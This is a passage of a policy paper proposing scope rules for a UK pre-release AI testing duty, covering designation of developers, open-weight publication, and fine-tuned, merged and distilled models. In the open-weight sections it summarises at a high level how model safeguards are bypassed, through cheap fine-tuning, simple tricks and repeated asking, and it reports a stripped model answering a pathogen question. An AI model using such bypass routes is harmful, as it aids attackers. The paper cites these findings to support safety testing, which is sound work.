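Outsiders lobby for designations as well as against them. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, reported that 25 organisations backed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. Some of the evidence came from the Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google's cloud business, a direct competitor. The CMA proposed the designation on 16 October 2026, and a decision is expected in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). AI companies would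 have the same reason to get their rivals designated, particularly if testing delayed the rivals' releases.

The Online Safety Act shows how criteria can leave out small but risky services. The Act became law in October 2023 and puts the heaviest duties on "Category 1" services. Regulations in force since February 2025 define these as services that recommend content to users and have more than 34 million UK users, or more than seven million if users can also forward or share content. Parliament had changed the bill so that ministers could include small but risky sites, but the minister followed Ofcom's advice and kept a minimum number of users in both Category 1 tests. A power to designate small developers might go unused in the same way.

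The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in the High Court. It feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 and have to let users verify their identity and let them block contributions from unverified users, which would disrupt editing by anonymous volunteers. The court rejected the claim in August 2025, partly because Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. But the judge warned ministers and Ofcom against imposing duties that would seriously impede Wikipedia. Ofcom had planned to publish its list that summer but delayed it until July 2026.

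Wikimedia sued over the criteria before anyone had been designated, so a scheme that sets criteria first and designates developers second gives opponents two chances to litigate. A university or charity that trained a large model for research could be in Wikimedia's position under an AI law. A power to exempt a developer, with published reasons, would resolve such cases faster than a court.

A discretionary power to designate developers could go unused for years, as a similar power in finance did. Since June 2023 the Treasury has been able to designate companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, such as large cloud providers. The regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had still designated no companies, and the Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers. Under the law, the Treasury "may" designate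 a company but has no deadline for deciding, so it could avoid an awkward choice by waiting.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, lets regulators of essential services designate a company that directly supplies an essential or digital service if a cyber incident there could disrupt the service and significantly affect the economy or society. These regulators know how much a power company depends on a supplier, but they are not experts on AI. They could also reach different conclusions about the same developer. For a testing duty, one body should make the assessment.

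Rights of appeal differ too. A company can challenge a strategic market status designation in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which examines whether the CMA acted lawfully and rationally but doesn't decide the case afresh. That standard would suit the designation of AI developers, because few judges could estimate a model's capabilities better than AISI.

### American lists made by agreement

The United States has produced two lists of AI developers without any statutory criteria. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check their controls,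 hire an outside auditor and give an independent board committee oversight. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to form the internal teams and hire the auditors.

The accord doesn't give any government body access to a model. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

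A separate set of agreements does cover testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. In May 2026 companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

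The table compares these lists with the four companies that the Commons business committee called to give evidence. A dash in the last column means only that reports of the agreements did not name the company.

| Company | Called by Commons committee | White House Accord | US testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
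| Meta | Yes | Yes | – |
| xAI | – | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | – | – | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | Yes | – |

Only three companies appear in every column, which weakens the claim that everyone knows who the frontier developers are. Nvidia is better known for selling chips to the others. Amazon, which trains its own large models, is on none of the lists, and neither is any Chinese company. These choices partly reflect the purpose of each list and partly who was willing to sign. A minister free to name any developer could easily copy the American lists and miss the same developers.

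Voluntary schemes attract lobbying too. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version allowed 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and quoted Politico calling the change a victory for the industry. British lobbyists could likewise accept designation and lobby to shorten the time AISI gets for each test.

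A proposal published by Lawfare, a national security law site, would have a self-regulatory body make rules that bind all frontier developers, rather than relying on their agreement. Appeals would go to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. This approach would also need a scope clause to define a frontier developer.

### The steps of a UK designation

A UK Act could set the criteria like this:

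> The Secretary of State must designate a developer if AISI estimates that the developer
> (a) has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or expects to within six months,
> (b) spent more than £750m on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in this one, or
> (c) has made a model that reaches the pass mark on a screening test for a listed capability.

The second criterion roughly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1bn threshold. The third covers developers such as DeepSeek, which may be too small to meet the other two. The word "must" requires the minister to designate developers who meet the criteria, which prevents the long inactivity seen in finance. The Act could allow an exception if the minister publishes reasons why testing the developer's models would serve no purpose.

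The time limits below add up to 77 days from when a developer meets a criterion to the decision on whether to designate it, less than a third of the time the CMA took to decide on Google's search business.

| Step | Time limit | Where delay or lobbying could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells AISI that it meets a criterion | 14 days | Developer disputes the count or says nothing |
| AISI checks the records and publishes a recommendation | 28 days | Incomplete records, or private pressure on AISI |
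| Minister issues a provisional notice and the developer responds | 21 days | Investment talks, foreign governments and rival companies |
| Minister decides and publishes the reasons | 14 days | Minister leaves the decision unmade |
| Testing duty begins | Same day | Developer asks for a further consultation on what the duty requires |
| Developer may appeal to a tribunal | 28 days to apply | Developer asks the tribunal to suspend the duty |
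| AISI reviews the designation | Every two years | Developer threatens to leave Britain unless released |

AISI must be able to start the process itself, from public information if necessary, or a developer could avoid designation by keeping quiet.

The minister's decision is the easiest step to delay, because doing nothing attracts little attention. The Act could make AISI's recommendation take effect after 14 days unless the minister rejects it in writing. A minister who wanted to protect a company would then have to sign a public rejection. Disclosing all meetings and letters about a pending designation would also help, though it wouldn't reveal informal conversations, such as those with ambassadors at social events.

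This assumes that AISI can make an unwelcome recommendation, but AISI is part of the government and depends on developers' goodwill for work outside the duty. Parliament could give AISI's head a fixed term and a statutory duty to publish recommendations unaltered, or give the whole decision to an independent regulator. A regulator would be further removed from ministers' investment talks, but it would take longer to set up and would still rely on AISI's specialists at first.

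A developer could also use the 77 days to release a model before the duty began. The provisional notice should therefore require access to any model due for release before the final decision. An appeal should not suspend the duty unless the tribunal finds that testing would cause irreversible harm, such as the exposure of trade secrets. A delayed launch should not be enough, since nearly every developer could claim one.

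For criterion (a), however, designation adds little except delay. A developer could owe the duty from the day it passes 10^26 operations, as under a plain compute threshold, without a minister's signature. The full procedure is more useful for (b) and (c), where spending needs interpretation or a small company has produced an unexpectedly strong model. Automatic coverage under (a) would also stop the companies with the largest models, which are best able to put pressure on a minister, from avoiding the duty that way.

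Strategic market status lasts five years, which is too long for AI. A developer that stops training large models should be able to ask at any time to be taken off the list of designated developers, and AISI should have 28 days to answer. Otherwise the list would slowly fill with companies that AISI no longer had any reason to test.

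## Covering open-weight releases

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, adding the developer or model to a list has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded. A testing duty is therefore most useful before publication, and the scope clause must define the moment of publication precisely.

### What publication changes

Users of a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can look for misuse, ban accounts, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these powers when it publishes a model's weights, because people can share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

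Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users can remove this training. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that users can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Sometimes they don't need to retrain the model at all. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which gave in after refusing a hacking task when asked again a few times.

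Publication also makes testing easier. AISI could test V4-Pro and Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission. CAISI, its American counterpart, also assessed GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, though well behind the best closed American models. A legal right to the weights adds little once anyone can download them, so the benefit of a testing duty is time to test before release. In the summer of 2026, AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the weights were public, so any warning would have come after the model had spread.

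### Fixing the moment

"Release" is too vague a word for the clause, because developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished safety work, as Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reported. Moonshot likewise announced in advance when it would publish K3's weights. AISI could use such an interval for its own tests if the clause treated publication as a separate event:

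> A developer must not make the weights of a covered model available to any person outside its control until 28 days after it has given AISI a complete copy.

"Any person" is deliberately wide. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. The clause would need an exception for cloud companies that store or run the weights on the developer's behalf.

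The 28-day wait goes a little further than a duty to give access, but it doesn't let anyone forbid publication. If AISI found on day 20 that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it could only warn the developer. Parliament could leave the power to halt deployment of closed models to a later Act, since a minister could still use it on models already in service. But a minister would have to use that power on an open-weight model before day 28, so the wait and the power should start together.

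AISI would also have to test open-weight models differently, and it has good reason to test them with their safeguards removed. Tech Policy Press describes a common objection to government review of these models, that officials would approve a version with safeguards while criminals used one without them. It gives the example of a researcher who asked a Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. AISI recommends audits with full access to the weights, in which testers train the model further for harmful purposes and measure the worst it can then do.

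Cheap models also let attackers try more often. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the simulation, but a test that allowed both models the same number of attempts would understate what V4-Pro can do for a given sum.

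Four weeks is too short for the most durable remedy, which is to remove harmful material from the training text. In work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that this was over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after pre-training. A developer would have to repeat pre-training to do this to a finished model, so the Act could require a developer that plans to publish weights to tell AISI before training starts.

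### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before an ability becomes available without safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score on an index of general ability to the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, because no better one had appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

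Other estimates of the general gap are slightly longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The gap is wider for cyberattacks. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

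All of these figures start from the public release of a closed model. Developers may have had the same ability privately for some time before, so the figures may understate the time since someone first built such a model.

The gap between closed and open models makes AISI's work easier in one respect. If the leading American companies keep cooperating, AISI will usually have tested a closed model of similar strength some months before the open one is released. It will already know roughly what the open model can do, and can spend its 28 days testing what happens after someone modifies it.

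### How each scope test treats an open-weight model

A compute threshold applies to open and closed models alike but, like a cost threshold, can miss developers that train efficiently. A compute threshold would have missed Moonshot's Kimi K2. The newsletter Interconnects describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

A revenue test is worse, because a model that is given away can be widely used without earning its developer anything. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. If British companies spent £300m a year running a free model on rented servers, all of that money could go to the servers' owners.

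A capability trigger set relative to the best model can miss open-weight models because they are a few months behind. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka uses. A trigger at 90% of that score would be 331. It would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, but miss Ergo, which scored 323, even though Ergo matches the best public model of early June. Fixed thresholds for particular dangers avoid this problem. If Parliament did choose a relative trigger, it should set a lower one for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, since AISI gets only one chance to test them before publication.

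Designation is hard to enforce overseas. A minister can send Moonshot or Z.ai a notice in China but can't collect a fine from a company with no staff, assets or sales in Britain. British businesses would still learn from the notice that the developer had ignored the duty, and the law could then put obligations on those businesses instead.

### Whether to exempt open-weight models

Some Western companies already use Chinese open-weight models in their products. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he praised as good, fast and cheap. One example doesn't show how common this is. A business that builds a product around such a model may find it slow and expensive to replace. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects low cost and ease of access to speed up adoption,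 which could embed systems developed abroad across the economy.

The committee counts "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as a separate gap from the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of a power to halt deployment. That separation makes sense, because an order to halt deployment would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* that Metreweli addressed a call for independent testing, including of open-weight models, to developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" and warned that "released models cannot be recalled".

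The case for an exemption is based on the benefits of open weights. A company can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can rely on the model staying available and unchanged. Researchers can examine how it works, and AISI's own transparency team depends on such access. Mozilla describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. In 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, warned that restricting the publication of weights could slow safety research and drive investment to more permissive countries.

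Companies on both sides of this dispute have commercial interests in it. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run these models, organised an open letter against limits on open weights. According to Masnick, a critic of Anthropic's position, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Closed developers gain if the law burdens competitors whose models are free. But the risks AISI describes do not depend on Anthropic's motives.

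A testing duty would preserve most of the benefits of open-weight release. The cassava model is small enough to fit on a phone and would fall below any sensible threshold. Researchers would get a large model four weeks later. Thousands of outside testers may well find a danger that AISI missed, but they would find it after everyone has the weights, which weakens the argument from independent scrutiny. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment, and a pre-publication test would supply part of it.

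The case for an exemption is stronger for universities and public bodies, which may lack the staff to deal with AISI. For example, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. AISI could do most of the work itself in such cases because the materials are already public.

Reynolds's fear of losing access to foreign technology also applies less to open-weight models. A developer can refuse to sell a closed model in Britain, but once it has published a model's weights anywhere, people in Britain can obtain a copy. This also means that a British law can't keep dangerous open-weight models out of the country.

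### The EU's partial exemption

Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act exempt developers of some open models from writing technical documentation for regulators, preparing information for companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. A developer that charges for the model can also lose the exemption.

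The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, either because its training compute exceeds the threshold or because the Commission has designated it. Llama 3.1 405B does not qualify, both because it is above the compute threshold and because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

European law therefore exempts open models from documentation duties but still requires safety evaluation of those that reach the level of systemic risk. A UK testing duty would apply only to models at about that level or above, so exempting open-weight models from it would go further than any exemption in the EU Act.

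### When the developer is out of reach

If a foreign developer ignores the duty, Parliament could turn to the website that hosts the weights, the cloud company that runs the model for customers, or the British business that uses it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that American export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, and the same applies to a UK testing duty.

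| Fallback duty-holder | What the law could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host, such as Hugging Face | Withhold downloads until AISI has tested the model | The developer can publish elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Leave the model out of its catalogue until then | It can't easily see what customers install on rented servers |
| UK business using the model | Check that AISI has tested it | Too many businesses, with little knowledge of the model |

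The host is closest to publication. AISI notes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, even though nobody can reverse its release. But developers can easily publish by other routes. In December 2023 the French company Mistral published a model by posting a file-sharing link on social media. A host also can't assess millions of uploads, so its duty should apply only to models that AISI has named.

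Cloud providers are easier to hold to account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have data centres and large customers in Britain, and each knows which models it offers as a ready-made service. A rule limited to that service would not require the providers to inspect what customers do on rented machines.

Businesses that use a model are easy to fine but poorly placed to prevent harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent it, and a retailer that downloads a chatbot knows almost nothing about how the developer trained it. If 500 businesses used the same model, a duty on each would produce 500 reports about one set of weights that AISI could download itself, and criminals using the model would not report.

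A fallback provision could therefore cover hosts and cloud providers and leave users out:

> If a developer publishes the weights of a model that AISI has named without first giving AISI 28 days to test them, no business may offer the model for download or as a service to users in the UK until AISI has had the weights for 28 days.

This would delay lawful users more than determined criminals, who would find another copy. It is useful mainly for pressing developers that want British customers to cooperate, since a rival that had cooperated could supply those customers from the first day. AISI would have to name the model early, perhaps when the developer announces it. If AISI named it a week after publication, hosts would be removing files that people had already copied.

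## Covering fine-tuned and other derivative models

A derivative is a model that someone makes by further training, merging or imitating an existing one. There are far too many derivatives for AISI to test, and most differ from their originals in ways that don't matter for safety. The scope clause has to pick out the few whose abilities or safeguards AISI can't predict from its test of the original.

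### When a test of the original is enough

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on 10 million words of its own contracts, or about 13 million tokens. The original developer may have trained the model on 15 trillion. The fine-tuned version will draft better contracts but will almost certainly be no better at designing pathogens, so AISI would gain nothing by testing it again.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, but the results of testing the original model with its safeguards off should still apply to most copies that people modify with similar effort. If the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, customers only upload training examples, and AISI can check whether the service accepts harmful ones.

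Heavy training by a second company is harder to anticipate. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. Fine-tuning always used less than 10% of the original compute, yet it clearly improved some abilities, particularly on narrow tasks. They add that it usually has little effect on general ability, but this should only partly reassure AISI, because breaking into computer systems is also a narrow task.

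When the original developer releases a new version of a model, the version's name is a poor guide to how much has changed. The developer may have fixed a minor fault or trained the model for another three months.

Developers typically merge two models by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. For models with a trillion parameters, this takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, a trivial amount of compute. The merged model may have both parents' skills or neither's in full, and the parents' test results aren't enough to tell which. If one parent was trained in advanced chemistry and the other was trained never to refuse a request, the merged model could be more dangerous than either.

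In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Testing the teacher gives a rough upper limit on what the student could have learned from it. AISI would still have to check the student's safeguards, which may be much weaker than the teacher's.

### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify what kind of modification creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their main indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

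For a base model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the figure for Kimi K2, the line is 10^24. The number of active parameters is the same in both stages, so it cancels out of the standard formula:

share of compute ≈ (tokens used in the modification) ÷ (tokens used in the original training)

The test is therefore roughly whether the modifier used a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Kimi K2, that would be more than five trillion tokens, far more than the law firm's 13 million.

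The Commission had considered a much lower threshold. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes an earlier version that used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that much computing costs around $4,000, compared with about $1.4m for 10^24 FLOP. The lower threshold would therefore have made many small firms providers.

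The Commission uses a share of the base model's compute because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat people who modify large models more harshly. But a share gives them a very generous allowance. For a base model of 10^26 FLOP, an outsider could add 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times the compute of Kimi K2's entire pre-training, without becoming a provider under the one-third test.

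Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, their limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, 10^23 being the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. This has the odd effect that a developer's secrecy can make the limit stricter for its customers. A company modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a limit of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if it knows or can estimate that figure, and a limit ten times lower, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if it can't.

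The provider of a modified model usually has to document only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and its provider takes on the full safety duties. A UK testing duty couldn't be limited to the modification, since AISI has to run the whole model to see what the change did. AISI could save time by using the original model's results as a baseline and repeating only the tests whose results are most likely to differ.

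The one-third rule appears to have been unchanged as of spring 2026, when the Commission's website listed no revision. The EU's AI Office has also published answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these cover how duties can shift when another company modifies a model. Nobody can yet be sure how firm the rule is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

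### Composer 2 as a test case

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. A user soon found a reference to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2's internal identifier. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, then confirmed that the company had used an open base model and said the base accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute.

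On that figure, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base model, which is nine times the one-third threshold. The conclusion holds even if Robinson's figure is imprecise. A modifier crosses the threshold once its own training makes up more than a quarter of the final model's total compute, so Cursor would have stayed below it only if the base model accounted for at least three-quarters.

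The absolute figures are less certain. Moonshot made K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, bringing its pre-training to roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor would then have added about 1.8 × 10^25, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25. That is well above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, although Moonshot's base model was below it. Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, but that would be hard to defend for a model with such a broad base.

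A British threshold of 10^26 would miss Composer 2 even if Cursor had to count all of Moonshot's training. AISI would reach it only through a screening test or designation. The episode also suggests a simple reporting rule: anyone who uses more than, say, 10^23 operations to modify a model must tell AISI which model they started from, so that officials don't have to learn it from an identifier that a company forgot to change.

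### The Californian approaches

SB 1047, the vetoed bill, treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if its developer had started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10m. Copies with smaller changes were "covered model derivatives", and the original developer's safety duties extended to them. For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, the compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one third. For a base model trained with 10^27, it is only 3%, so the modifier would become responsible much sooner. The bill would not have covered Composer 2, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, was too small to be a covered model.

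The definition of a derivative had a gap. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10m. Read literally, this definition left out every copy fine-tuned for less than $10m. A person who spent $100 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards would have made neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A court might have avoided this result by interpreting the definition differently, but a UK drafter can prevent the problem by setting no minimum cost for derivatives.

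SB 53, the law California enacted, has a gap that might let two companies split a training run, whether they are subsidiaries of the same parent or unrelated. One could publish a model trained with just under 10^26 operations and the other could train it further, past that threshold, and arguably neither would be a frontier developer.

Making the second company count the first company's operations would close that gap, but it would also put any hobbyist who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a published model trained with 10^26 operations above the threshold. A UK clause can count inherited compute only if it also requires the modifier to have done substantial training itself.

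SB 53 also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act's definitions don't explain that phrase. The omission matters little for a reporting duty, since a cautious developer can publish another report. But a testing duty could delay a release by weeks, so developers would have a reason to argue that their changes were not substantial.

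### Distillation

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer has the teacher answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and discards the bad answers. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token. A developer with access to the teacher's internal probabilities can also train the student to match those, which gives the student more information per token.

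Fine-tuning a model on samples prepared with a stronger one can transfer a lot of ability for very little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 samples that it had prepared with its R1 model. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen base reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's samples.

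If each sample had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model, so DeepSeek added less than 0.1%, far below the one-third threshold. Including the compute used to generate the samples would barely change that share. The Commission's guidelines count that compute when the generated text is private, but they exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, which is the source of most of the student's new ability.

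The distillation clause that New York dropped from the RAISE Act would not have covered the DeepSeek student model, because it cost far less than $5m to train. The clause defined distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so a developer could also have argued that its student was no smaller than the teacher or lacked similar capabilities.

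Distillation would also be hard to prove. The public web now contains a great deal of AI-generated text, so almost every new model unintentionally learns something from older ones. Developers can also distil models deliberately and in secret. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Ansari finds that regulators have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to get round a threshold, as is also the case with reported compute figures.

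For a testing duty, it seems better to give a distilled model the same screening test as any other model, regardless of how it was trained. If a developer distils a smaller, cheaper version of its own model, and AISI has already tested the original, AISI could check only the smaller version's safeguards, provided it does worse than the original on every screening test. AISI shouldn't limit its checks in this way if the developer gave the smaller version extra training in a dangerous field, because it could then outperform the original in that field.

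### A material change in capability or safeguards

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee instead favours requiring a fresh assessment whenever a model's capabilities or safeguards change materially, regardless of how much compute the change used. It argues more generally that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

This would cover many changes that a compute share misses. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank six ways to customise a model, from writing better prompts to distillation. The first four involve no training. For example, a business can change the settings that control how varied the answers are, or connect the model to its own documents. Most such changes are harmless, but giving a model strong hacking tools can make it much better at attacking computers without any further training.

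| Change to a tested model | One-third rule | Material-change trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes its safeguards with a few dozen examples | Original model | Fresh assessment |
| Its developer gives it much better hacking tools | Original model | Fresh assessment |
| Someone merges two fine-tuned copies | Probably the original model, since merging takes almost no compute | Fresh assessment if abilities or refusals change |
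| A company adds half as much training again, with little effect | New model | No fresh assessment |

EU law already has a similar rule for AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company can become a system's new provider if its changes make the system high-risk, for example by moving it into a more sensitive field. The think tank adds that this test is difficult to apply to general-purpose models and AI agents because their intended purpose and risk category can be hard to identify.

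The main drawback is that a developer can add up FLOP before it starts work, but can't be sure whether a change is material until it has tested the result, and even then two experts may disagree. English planning law has had a similar problem for decades. A "material change" in the use of land generally needs planning permission, and the courts treat materiality as a question of fact and degree. Owners manage because regulations list some changes that never need permission, and because they can ask the council for a certificate that a planned use is lawful. AISI could likewise publish a list of exempt changes, such as translation into new languages, and answer requests for a ruling within seven days.

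If the trigger applied to everyone, it would also cover far too many people. Thousands of hobbyists publish open-weight models with the safeguards removed, which counts as a material change. AISI would learn little from testing these versions that it hadn't learned by removing the safeguards itself, and the people with the worst intentions wouldn't submit theirs. The trigger is more useful for a developer that controls a closed model, because the public then depends on safeguards that only the developer can weaken.

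Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that the modification has created or worsened. They designed it for the EU's wider duties, including liability for defective products. For a UK testing duty, a score on AISI's screening tests could partly replace this check and leave less to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

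### New versions and small steps

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the EU treats all later development by the original developer, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life rather than as a new model. This works in the EU because providers of the riskiest models must keep assessing them throughout that life. The same definition would create a serious loophole in a UK duty that required only one test per model, because a developer could submit a modest model and then keep training it without having to submit it to AISI again.

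Outsiders can exploit the one-third rule by modifying the same model one after another. Suppose four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of a model that began at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 3.9, 5.1, 6.6 and then 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the original. Yet none of the four exceeds the one-third threshold if each compares the compute it added with the total for the version it received. The guidelines don't clearly prevent this.

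A material-change trigger has the same weakness if the developer compares each version with the one before. If the trigger were a five-point gain on a screening test, a model whose monthly updates each added two points would never reach it, though the model would be 24 points better after a year. If the developer had to compare each version with the last one AISI tested, the third update would require a test.

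A clause for tested models could therefore read:

> (1) A developer must submit a new version of its model to AISI before release if, since AISI last tested the model,
> (a) the developer has increased the model's total training compute by more than 10%,
> (b) the model's score on any screening test has risen by more than five points, or
> (c) the developer has removed or weakened a safeguard on which AISI's assessment relied.
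>
> (2) A person who further trains another developer's model must submit the result if the further training used more than 10^23 operations and paragraph (1)(b) applies to the result.
>
> (3) A change of name does not affect these duties.

The five-point margin in (1)(b) allows for chance. On a test with 1,000 questions, two equally capable versions will often differ by two points and only rarely by five. The developer should run the screening test with the tools it plans to offer customers, so that the score reflects any gains from better tools even when the weights stay the same.

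Paragraph (2) exempts hobbyists and most business customers, since 10^23 operations cost about $140,000 at the prices used above. It would also exempt a student model that cost as little to train as DeepSeek's. That is tolerable if AISI has tested the teacher, but a cheap student of an untested teacher could escape testing unless the general screening rule covers it. If AISI had never tested the base model, a company like Cursor would have no earlier score to compare with and would have to meet the ordinary pass mark.

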